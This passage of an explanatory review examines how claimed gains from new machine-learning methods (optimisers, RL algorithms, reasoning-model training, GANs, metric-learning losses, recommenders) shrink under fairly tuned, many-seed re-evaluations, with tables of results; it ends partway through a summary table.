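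They tuned in three phases. First, they changed one hyperparameter at a time for every optimiser, keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss, until no change helped. This identified the few settings whose best values depend on the model's size or the amount of text, and they tuned those again on larger models. A full search at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they fitted a formula to the earlier results and used it to predict the best settings.

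"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" found that AdamW had been a weak baseline in several earlier papers, which used a training recipe from GPT-3. Changing only the recipe's learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, a gain as large as the advantage most inventors of new optimizers had claimed over it.

| Optimiser | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Speedup after equal tuning, models up to 520M parameters |
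|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3×, at most 1.4× |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3×, at most 1.4× |
| Mars | 2× | under 1.2× on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | under 1.2× on average |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant speedup |

Soap's claim was the closest to the measured value, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but Wen and colleagues found that the Sophia team's software did not fully shuffle the training text. This lowered AdamW's best learning rate, so the baseline was slow even when properly tuned.

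Using the same hyperparameters for every optimiser would also have been unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar method. Comparing optimisers partway through training can be misleading, because their loss curves may cross several times before it ends.

The optimisers kept some advantage far more often than the Transformer variants did. Seven of the ten generally beat AdamW on models up to 520 million parameters, two roughly matched it while using less memory, and Sophia showed no clear gain. Most of these optimisers were real improvements if any saving counts, but almost none delivered the saving their inventors announced.

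### Does the advantage shrink as models grow?

Muon and Soap do best because they treat each layer's parameters as a matrix, while AdamW adjusts every parameter separately. But at 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues measured a speedup over AdamW of only about 1.1× for both. The model trained with Muon did no better on ten standard tests, averaging 67.0% against 67.2% for the one trained with AdamW. By extrapolation, they predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

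Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, blame this decline on poorly chosen settings. Large models take too much compute to tune fully, so the result depends on how researchers extrapolate from small ones. Qiu and colleagues used theory to work out how the learning rate and weight decay should change with model size. With those rules, Muon, Soap and a related method stayed close to 1.4× faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared without them.

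The disagreement depends on whether Wen and colleagues found good enough settings for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, they checked their formula against a full search only for AdamW. A small error for Muon could matter a great deal, since Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in computation. The 1.1× estimate therefore looks cautious, and it isn't settled.

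Some of the same researchers published a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Using a slightly different architecture, they again found that ordinary Muon's speedup was only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. They then introduced Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training, and reported that it raised the speedup to 20–30%.

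That figure comes from Hyperball's inventors and needs the same scrutiny as the claims they corrected. On a public benchmark that counts training steps to a target loss, Muon took 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a lower loss than AdamW, but the team had chosen the hyperparameters for both by hand.

The ranking also depends on what the comparison holds equal. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 settings for each optimiser on small language and image models, then reran the best ones with five seeds. Given the same data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 matched pairs. Given the same training time, AdamW did better on both language models, because Muon's extra calculations took more than half the running time. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that better software can cut the overhead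 to under 10%, so this result reflects one implementation on one processor.

Muon also depended more on tuning in that experiment. With one randomly chosen setting, its result was on average 13.7% worse than the best from its 23 settings, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten settings, both were within 1% of their best. A team that tries very few settings might therefore reject Muon even though it would win after a proper search.

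Developers of large models have adopted Muon anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with it, and still gives its claimed efficiency as roughly twice AdamW's. Those models show that Muon works at a far larger scale than the controlled comparisons covered, but not how much training a well-tuned AdamW would have needed.

Lower pretraining loss may not lead to a better finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pretraining text, models pretrained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. Larger models needed less text per parameter for AdamW to overtake Muon.

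*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports the opposite for models of 1.2 billion parameters pretrained on eight times the usual amount of text. The model pretrained with Muon scored higher than the one pretrained with AdamW on all four tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, whichever optimiser was used for fine-tuning. On school mathematics problems, the best scores were 33.8% with Muon pretraining and 27.8% with AdamW pretraining. The stated margins of error cover three fine-tuning seeds for each combination of optimisers but no variation between pretraining runs, so part of the gap could be due to chance in pretraining.

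## Which reinforcement-learning gains survived many seeds?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Scores vary a lot between runs because the agent's actions determine what data it learns from next, so small chance differences early in training can grow into large ones.

In a robot-simulation experiment in *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs with the same seed produced the same learning curve, while five runs with different seeds but otherwise identical settings produced widely different curves.

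### One algorithm that looked like two

Researchers began to document the problem around 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, a popular algorithm at the time, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that has to learn to run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A significance test comparing the two groups gave p = 0.0016.

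Henderson and colleagues don't explain how they divided the ten runs into two groups of five. With a random split, a p-value that small should turn up about once in 600 attempts. But there are 126 possible splits, and comparing the best five with the worst five typically gives a p-value of about 0.003, even when all ten scores come from the same bell curve. The experiment is good evidence that picking among runs can produce a convincing gain where none exists, but it doesn't measure how often an honest comparison with five seeds goes wrong.

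There was reason to worry at the time that researchers were selecting their best runs. Henderson and colleagues cite papers that reported only the top few of several runs, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions public codebases with a built-in search for the best seed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did every paper they reviewed.

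The choice of code mattered more than the seed. With the same hyperparameters, three public versions of TRPO had average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. A team that used the third version as its baseline could have reported a ninefold improvement just by switching to the first. The ranking of algorithms also depended on the task. Of four algorithms, DDPG came first on HalfCheetah and last on the other three tasks, while TRPO did the reverse.

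### Gains that came from the code

TRPO's successor, PPO, became one of the most widely used algorithms in the field. Both try to stop any single update from changing the agent's behaviour too much. TRPO does this by solving a constrained optimisation problem at every step, while PPO uses clipping, which takes less computation and removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set ratio. Researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's higher scores.

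But the standard PPO code also contained nine details that the original paper barely mentioned or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate during training. The TRPO baseline had none of them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, therefore tested both algorithms with and without such details, and trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. These are the average rewards on three simulated robots:

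| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison was between the first row and the last, where PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Averaged over the two algorithms, adding the details raises the score by 408 points on Walker2d, 397 on Hopper and 288 on Humanoid. That gain is more than 80% of PPO's lead on Walker2d and Hopper, and it exceeds PPO's lead on Humanoid.

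The Humanoid result is less secure than the others. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of implementation details for TRPO but ran PPO with its standard ones, so TRPO had the larger tuning budget. A version of PPO without clipping had the same tuning advantage, and it scored higher on all three robots than a version with clipping but none of these details.

PPO's gain over TRPO survived many seeds. The released PPO code performed better than the released TRPO code and took less compute to run. However, the explanation that clipping caused the gain did not hold up, so a researcher who added clipping to another algorithm in the hope of a similar gain would probably have copied the wrong part.

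### Rankings that changed after a hundred runs

By 2021 many researchers were testing algorithms on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which the agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Most papers reported three or five runs and compared algorithms by their median score across the games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each algorithm's 100 to see how much a published median might have differed with other seeds.

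The medians varied too much to support some of the published rankings. The algorithm DER, for example, was probably better than OTR, although its published score was lower. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For SPR, the newest of the five algorithms, the bias with five runs was about a third of its average lead over one competitor. A team would have needed about 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement reliably by comparing medians.

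One reversal came from a difference in scoring, not from seeds. CURL had appeared to beat DER, but CURL's inventors had reported the highest score reached during training, while others reported the score at the end. Taking the highest of several scores inflates the result, as the expected-best formula predicts. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far above CURL's published result.

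Agarwal and colleagues also examined Procgen, a set of 16 games, and estimated how likely an algorithm was to beat the one it was claimed to improve on in a randomly chosen game. Several of the claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance, and one had 40–50%. These figures compare single runs, so a small but real gain can have a 60% chance of winning, and they don't imply that a third or more of the claims were false. On a set of robot-control tasks, though, most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they were claimed to beat, and the researchers concluded that many of the reported gains were spurious.

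Since most laboratories can't do 100 runs, they recommended publishing confidence intervals and replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores. Like the median, it ignores extreme results, but it varies much less, so a team can detect the same improvement with far fewer runs.

### Tuning mattered more than seeds in 160,000 runs

More seeds help only if the seed is the main source of uncertainty. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), Omi, Bae and colleagues tested this at a scale that earlier researchers could not reach. They trained 162,864 agents with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of GPU time. The tasks included robot control, navigation and Atari games. They tried about 200 hyperparameter settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset.

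Omi and colleagues then measured how much scores varied between hyperparameter settings in each of 731 combinations, which they call cells. They compared this with the variation across five seeds of one strong setting, at the 95th percentile of the search. Hyperparameters caused more variation than seeds in 92% of cells, and in 83% after they removed outlying settings.

Running many seeds therefore can't make up for a badly tuned baseline, as in the earlier example of two identical optimisers. Omi and colleagues found that trying 25–50 settings was usually enough to get most of the benefit of tuning in the robot-control and navigation tasks, although the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle.

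Tuning the algorithms changed several conclusions. IQL trailed BCQ when both algorithms used the recommended settings or the closest available, but overtook it after tuning. Behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions, had often been near the bottom of earlier rankings but moved towards the middle once tuned. A version that learns only from the better recordings came first on the Atari games.

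The 92% figure partly reflects how widely the team searched. A broad search includes settings that hardly learn, which no competent researcher would publish. Among the best quarter of settings, hyperparameters and seeds caused about equal variation, so seeds still matter once a team has tuned both methods properly. Similarly, Bouthillier and colleagues had earlier found that hyperparameter searches caused about as much variation in results as changing a model's starting values.

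Seeds may also matter more in ordinary reinforcement learning than they did in the study by Omi and colleagues, which tested offline learning. An offline agent learns from fixed recordings and never influences its training data. This removes the feedback that makes runs diverge, so their ratio may not apply to experiments like those of Henderson and colleagues.

Running more seeds also can't compensate for a narrow choice of tasks. Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 12 datasets, the number used in one influential paper, from a collection of 57 robot-control and navigation datasets. In about 24% of these sets, the best method differed from the best method on all 57. With sets of 20, it still differed in 15%.

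### Reasoning in language models

The same questions arose again when researchers began using reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics. The model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that reached correct answers. A popular algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem and favours those that score above the group's average.

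Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated many of the released models on six sets of mathematics problems. They first measured the random variation in scores. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. AIME'24, a popular test from an American school competition, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

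Across 20 seeds, scores for nine models varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40. Hochlehnert and colleagues call these figures standard deviations, but they are probably ranges, because chance alone can't produce a standard deviation much above 9 points on a 30-problem test. Running the same model on different computers changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, changed scores by up to 15 points.

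They then tested every model with the same software, tuning the sampling settings for each one. They used ten seeds for the three smallest sets of problems and three seeds for the others. The next table shows each model's average score over all six sets and the change from its starting model. R1-Distill is a small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The Qwen models are base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

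| Starting model | After reinforcement learning | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | +4.6 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | FastCuRL | +4.5 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | II-Thought | +3.1 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | STILL-3 | +1.9 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS, three versions | −0.4 to +0.6 |
| R1-Distill 7B | Light-R1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Oat-Zero | +10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | LIMR | +9.2 |
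| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | +7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open Reasoner Zero | +17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | +12.1 |

Open-RS is the clearest failure. Its inventors had reported gains of 10–15% on several of these tests, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the eight models that started from R1-Distill, they judged only DeepScaleR to be robustly better. (They also tested two models whose training had aimed at shorter answers, which did not improve accuracy.)

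That verdict is a little harsh on FastCuRL, whose average gain was almost the same as DeepScaleR's. Hochlehnert and colleagues objected that FastCuRL's improvement on AIME'24 did not carry over to the newer AIME'25, which suggests that it had adapted too closely to the older test. But it still beat R1-Distill by 4.7 points on AIME'25, and a simple t-test on the published figures gives p = 0.03, compared with about 0.002 for DeepScaleR. One or two of the eight gains clearly survived, depending on how strict the standard is.

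Gains over base models survived much more often. All the Qwen models in the table improved, as did two smaller ones. Most were still no better than Qwen's own instruction-trained versions. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception, beating its instruction-trained counterpart on five of the six tests.

Training on worked solutions from stronger models was more dependable than reinforcement learning in these tests. OpenThinker, trained this way, averaged 14 points more than the instruction-trained Qwen model it started from. The comparison between methods is uneven, though, because OpenThinker could learn from a better model, while the models trained with reinforcement learning had to find solutions themselves.

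These seeds changed only the random choice of words during testing. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested one released copy of each model and did not repeat the training. The results are good evidence that the released copy of DeepScaleR is better than R1-Distill, but another training run with the same method might have gained much less. All the models were small, so the results are weak evidence about the far larger training runs behind commercial systems.

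### Understated baselines and random rewards

Even a large gain may result from testing the starting model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model well below the one reported by its developers or by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In several, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested starting model.

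One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, had attracted attention by reporting that Qwen2.5-Math 7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, when rewarded at random. With correct rewards, the model gained 28.8 points. But the paper put the untrained model's score at about 49%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Against that higher baseline, the model would have gained only about 6 points from random rewards.

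Chandak and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent learning in such papers is adaptation to the test's format. A base model may solve a problem but write the answer in a form that the checking program doesn't recognise. Training can fix this, but so can a better prompt or a few worked examples, without changing the model. This effect may also account for part of the large gains over base models in the table above.

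The audit has a weakness, because it compares a trained model's score from one test set-up with an untrained model's score from another. If the second set-up tends to produce higher scores, it might have raised the trained model's score too, leaving the gain intact. Settling this requires testing both models in the same way, and Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual answers so that others can do so. Until then, the audit gives reason to doubt the claimed gains but doesn't prove them false.

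Random rewards could also have a real effect without teaching the model anything new. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave GRPO a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. An older algorithm, REINFORCE, behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever action the model was already more likely to choose. If a model's existing tendencies suit mathematics problems, strengthening them may raise its score. This would help explain why random rewards often failed with other families of models, as *Spurious Rewards* itself reported.

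*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes two more ways a gain can be overstated. The trained model may be allowed more computation during testing than the baseline. Training may also teach a model to guess at questions it would previously have declined to answer, which raises the number of correct answers without improving its reasoning.

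Some recent comparisons use better statistics but still have questionable baselines. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) introduces CompPO and compares it with GRPO over five seeds. CompPO's final accuracy was 61.4%, against 53.8% for GRPO. Every CompPO run beat every GRPO run, and the lead held at three learning rates, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But GRPO learned from only 16 solutions per update, and a stronger GRPO baseline that used 64 was trained only once. The result also comes from CompPO's inventors, so it needs an independent test.

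*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), an independent comparison, tested 20 variants of DPO, an algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate model to score them. In 100 training runs under identical conditions, an average of five per variant, none beat the original DPO by a statistically significant margin after a correction for the number of tests. With so few runs and such a strict threshold, a variant would need a true lead of more than three times the standard deviation between runs to have an 80% chance of passing, so the experiment could easily have missed modest gains.

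Larger differences appeared between families of algorithms. A version of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on models with 1.5 billion parameters. But some rankings reversed between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which extra seeds at one size would not have revealed.

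## What did re-evaluations find for GANs, metric learning and recommender systems?

Researchers in image generation, image search and product recommendation have also repeated published comparisons under more equal conditions. In all three fields, most of the claimed improvements over older methods shrank or disappeared, though a few newer methods kept part of their advantage.

### Image generators and the tuning budget

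A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

The first GAN paper offered two versions of the loss. The second, called non-saturating, gives the generator a stronger learning signal. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) attributes the many alternatives that followed to the practical success of GANs combined with the lack of any measure of how they fail.

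In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared the two original versions of the GAN with five later ones. They used the same network design for every version except BEGAN, whose discriminator works differently. For each version, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings on each of four image datasets, then retrained with the best setting 50 times using new seeds. Repeating the experiments would take almost seven years on one graphics processor.

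Their main measure of quality was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image classifier converts real and generated images into lists of features, and a many-dimensional bell curve approximates each collection. If the real images have mean μ₁ and covariance matrix Σ₁, and the generated ones have μ₂ and Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the average features and the second compares how they vary, so a generator that makes excellent pictures of only a few kinds of object gets a poor score. Lower is better. Real photographs from CIFAR-10's training set score about 5 against those in its test set. FID's main weakness is that a generator that merely copied its training images would do just as well.

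These are the average scores after tuning:

| Method | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first version | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Original, non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
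| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any later method consistently beat the original non-saturating GAN. The five newer methods had a better average than the original in 11 of 20 comparisons, about what chance would give. WGAN GP ranked first on faces but last on digits.

The ranking also depended on how much computation went into tuning. Lucic and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from each method's 100 results and recorded the best score in each, to estimate what a team could expect from a smaller search. A weak method with a large tuning budget could outscore a strong method with a small one. At small budgets, the scores varied so much that no comparison was statistically significant. Differences between the methods mattered less as the budget grew.

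WGAN's score depended heavily on its settings. With the recommended settings, which its inventors had chosen for other networks, it scored 154.5 on CIFAR-10. The search lowered that to 55.2, an improvement about three times as large as the gap between the best and worst GANs in the table. A team that used the recommended settings for its WGAN baseline could have reported a large gain with almost any method.

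The table doesn't quite support the paper's claim that most of the methods reach similar scores. On faces, the averages run from 30.0 to 65.6, while the standard deviation between seeds is at most 4.2. WGAN has a lower average than the non-saturating original on all four datasets, and on three of them the lead is far too large to be explained by variation between seeds. All 50 seeds use the best setting from a single hyperparameter search, so part of the lead could be luck in that search. But WGAN had one more hyperparameter to tune, which makes a random search harder. WGAN was probably a real improvement on these datasets. The other four newer methods helped on some kinds of image and hurt on others.

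Two details of the scoring may have favoured unstable methods. Lucic and colleagues used the best FID from any checkpoint of a training run, measured against test images, which helps a method more if its score fluctuates during training. They also excluded outlying runs from the averages. All the images were small and the network was modest, and they warned that larger networks and harder datasets might produce bigger differences between methods.

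*StudioGAN* (2022), a later benchmark and software library covering 30 existing GANs, reports that one popular architecture, StyleGAN2, tends to make more varied but lower-quality images than another, BigGAN. Lucic and colleagues could not have found this difference because they held the architecture fixed and varied mainly the loss. The result therefore doesn't overturn theirs, but it suggests that their conclusion shouldn't be extended to every change to a GAN.

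### Thirteen years of losses for image search

Metric learning trains a model to turn each image into a point in space, so that pictures of the same thing lie close together and pictures of different things lie far apart. A search engine can then answer a query with the nearest points. The classic contrastive loss, from 2006, works on pairs of images:

loss = max(0, d₁ − m₁) + max(0, m₂ − d₂)

Here d₁ is the distance between two images of the same class and d₂ the distance between two images of different classes. The loss falls to zero once the matching pair is closer than m₁ and the non-matching pair is farther apart than m₂. The triplet loss, equally old, requires only that an image be closer to a matching image than to a non-matching one by some margin. Dozens of refinements followed, and by 2019 many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

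In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that the published comparisons had rarely been fair. One widely cited paper ran its new method on the ResNet-50 network, while the competing methods used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 finds a correct nearest image 48.7% of the time on a dataset of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. The code for another method froze part of the network during training. According to a comment in the code, this added two points of accuracy, but the paper doesn't mention it. Most papers also had no validation set and reported the highest of the test scores measured at intervals during training.

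Many papers copied their baseline scores for the old losses from earlier work, and some of those scores seem to come from a single 2016 paper. That paper's version of the contrastive loss used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images gave 16 pairs out of a possible 496. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1.

Musgrave and colleagues retested 13 losses, one of them also in combination with a method for choosing informative pairs. They used the same network, image sizes and augmentation for every loss. To tune each loss, they ran 50 rounds of an automated search and scored every round by fourfold cross-validation. This meant dividing the training classes into four groups, training on three, measuring accuracy on the fourth, and rotating until each group had been held out once. They did not use the test classes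 for tuning. With the best settings for each loss, they then trained the network ten times.

The next table gives the percentage of queries whose nearest image is correct when the four cross-validation models are combined into one. The averages over the newer methods were calculated for this report from the published results.

| Dataset | Contrastive (2006) | Triplet (2006) | Average of 12 newer methods | Best newer method |
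|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1 | 64.2 | 65.9 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 81.8 | 79.1 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Online products | 73.1 | 72.7 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

Across the three datasets, the newer methods average 74.4% and the contrastive loss averages 74.3%. On the bird dataset, the contrastive loss beats all 12 newer methods. The relative improvements reported in the published papers often exceeded 100% over the contrastive loss and approached 50% over the triplet loss. In the re-evaluation, the average newer method improves on the triplet loss by about 3%.

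"Flat" slightly understates the progress, though. Eight of the 12 newer methods beat the contrastive loss on both cars and products, and the largest leads, of three to four points, are well outside the margins of error. On a stricter measure, which checks whether all the nearest images are correct and not just the first, the best newer method is 13% ahead of the contrastive loss on cars. Some of the progress came from research on face recognition, which produced two of the strongest losses, CosFace and ArcFace. Metric-learning papers had consistently left these two losses out of their comparisons. Overall, the real gains were a small fraction of what the papers claimed.

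Musgrave and colleagues tuned the settings inside each loss but fixed the network's learning rate and the batch size, and those values may suit some losses better than others. This is the most serious weakness in the retest, and the 2021 comparison of Transformer variants shares it. FastAP, one of the newer losses, came last on bird images with batches of 32 but caught up with the rest with batches of 256.

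Musgrave and colleagues also tested only losses, not methods that add networks or combine several models in more elaborate ways. Their retest includes no loss newer than 2019, so it can't show whether later ones follow the same pattern. Two other groups began fairer comparisons at about the same time, but according to Musgrave and colleagues, neither dealt with tuning on test data.

### Neural recommenders against nearest neighbours

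A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products a person will like. In the standard research task, the system is given a table of which users have chosen which items, and must produce a short ranked list of further items for each user. An old and simple method, called nearest-neighbour, recommends items similar to those the user already chose, counting two items as similar if the same people chose both. From about 2015, neural networks came to dominate the research literature.

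In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) found 18 papers proposing neural recommendation methods at four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018. They counted a paper as reproducible if they could get working code and at least one of its datasets. When the code was missing, they wrote to all the paper's authors and waited 30 days. Only seven papers were reproducible. For each, they reran the original experiment with the same data and measures, and added simple baselines, each tuned with 35 trials.

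Simple methods often beat six of the seven. The exception, Mult-VAE, was 10–20% more accurate than the best simple baseline. But on Netflix data it scored almost the same as SLIM, a linear method from 2011, on the measure both were tuned for (0.3756 against 0.3745). Mult-VAE was still a few per cent better on another measure, so part of its gain remained.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019; final journal version 2021) extended the work to 26 papers. Twelve were reproducible, including the seven from the first study. Simple, long-known methods such as nearest neighbours outperformed eight of the 12. When the team added older machine-learning methods such as SLIM to the comparison, only Mult-VAE was still clearly ahead, and on just one dataset. The team trained about 41,000 models in total. Because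 the two studies overlap, only five of the second study's 11 failures are new.

Two of the outperformed neural methods, CDL and CVAE, did beat all the baselines on one small dataset, in a test where the system knew only one past choice per user. On a denser version of the same data, however, their results show how new methods in a field can improve on earlier ones and still do worse than a simpler method. CVAE's inventors used CDL as a baseline and beat it, and the re-evaluation confirmed that gain. CVAE placed 8.1% of the items each user wanted in its top 50, compared with 5.8% for CDL. A nearest-neighbour method that compared only the items' descriptions placed 19.9%.

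Other gains came from mistakes in testing. SpectralCF scored about 50% better than the strongest simple baseline on one film dataset, but only with the training and test split its inventors supplied. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that popular films were far more dominant in that test set than they would be in a random split. When they split the data at random, SpectralCF did no better than recommending the most popular films to everybody. They also report that the inventors of seven of the 12 methods used test scores to decide when to stop training.

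Researchers in this field have many ways to find a favourable result. The 12 papers used 18 datasets between them and evaluated recommendation lists of 1 to 300 items. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues calculated that a researcher who computes ten accuracy measures and reports only those significant at the 5% level has a 40% chance of reporting an improvement when there is none. That figure assumes the measures are independent. In practice they tend to rise and fall together, so the true risk is lower, but still well above 5%.

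The team tuned the baselines afresh but ran all but one of the neural methods with their published settings. It justified this by arguing that those settings were already the best for the same data and procedure. This is reasonable, though less so where the team had to correct the rule for when to stop training, since other settings might then have worked better.

The number of baselines matters too. The 2021 version draws on 13, and a neural method counts as beaten if any suitable one does better. If a neural method were exactly as good as each of six baselines and luck alone decided the order, it would come first only one time in seven. One of the 13 baselines also dates from 2019, after all the neural methods, so losing to it doesn't make an earlier claim false. The studies therefore show that these methods were not the advance on the state of the art that their inventors claimed, which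 is a weaker conclusion than that neural recommenders are usually worse. The rates also describe only papers with usable code, and are even less informative about unpublished ideas.

Neural Collaborative Filtering (NCF) became a standard baseline for later neural methods, but Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that older methods matched or beat it on both of its datasets. They cite a separate study by Rendle and colleagues that reached the same conclusion. NCF was also slow to train, taking four hours on a well-known film dataset compared with four minutes for SLIM.

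It is harder to say whether newer neural recommenders have done better. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) reviewed 51 papers from a conference track set up in 2020 for such re-evaluations. They conclude that the track has improved transparency and documentation, but that its papers rely on a limited set of datasets, algorithms and test procedures. Many of the papers also extend earlier experiments with new models or measures instead of strictly repeating them. Re-evaluations are now more common in the field, but that alone doesn't show that its recent gains are real.

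### Plain training on unfamiliar data

A fourth case comes from domain generalisation, where a model trains on images from several sources, such as photographs and paintings, and must then classify images from a source it has never seen, such as sketches. The obvious baseline is to pool all the training images and train as usual. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared this baseline with eight specialised algorithms on seven datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test source, and ran the whole study, including the search for settings, three times to guard against a lucky run. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

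Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, while the specialised algorithms ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. Plain training also beat the best previously published results on four common datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but that comparison is uneven because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network and stronger augmentation than most earlier work. They say their results don't refute the earlier papers, since some competing methods might also improve with the same techniques.

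Choosing an algorithm's settings is unusually difficult in this field because researchers are not supposed to use images from the test source to do it. On a set of artificially coloured digits, an algorithm called IRM scored 51.8% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using the training sources, about the same as plain training. When they used data from the test source instead, IRM rose to 70.2% and plain training to only 58.5%. IRM could apparently help on this task, but nobody could have found the right settings without data from the test source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

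No algorithm beat plain training by more than a point on average over the seven datasets, even with access to the test source. The study covers only algorithms available by mid-2020, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built their test software so that developers could add newer algorithms and compare them with the same baseline.

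## What do survival rates say about all the ideas that were tried?

When researchers retest machine-learning methods under more equal conditions, the share that keep their advantage ranges from none to all:

| Methods retested | Standard for survival | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 51 Transformer variants (2021) | Lower final loss than the baseline | 15 (29%) |
| The same 51 | Better on all five quality measures, with no extra parameters | 4 (8%) |
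| 19 newer Transformer changes (2026) | Accuracy more than two standard deviations above the baseline | 6 (32%) |
| The same 19 | Still significant after a correction for the number of tests | 2 (11%) |
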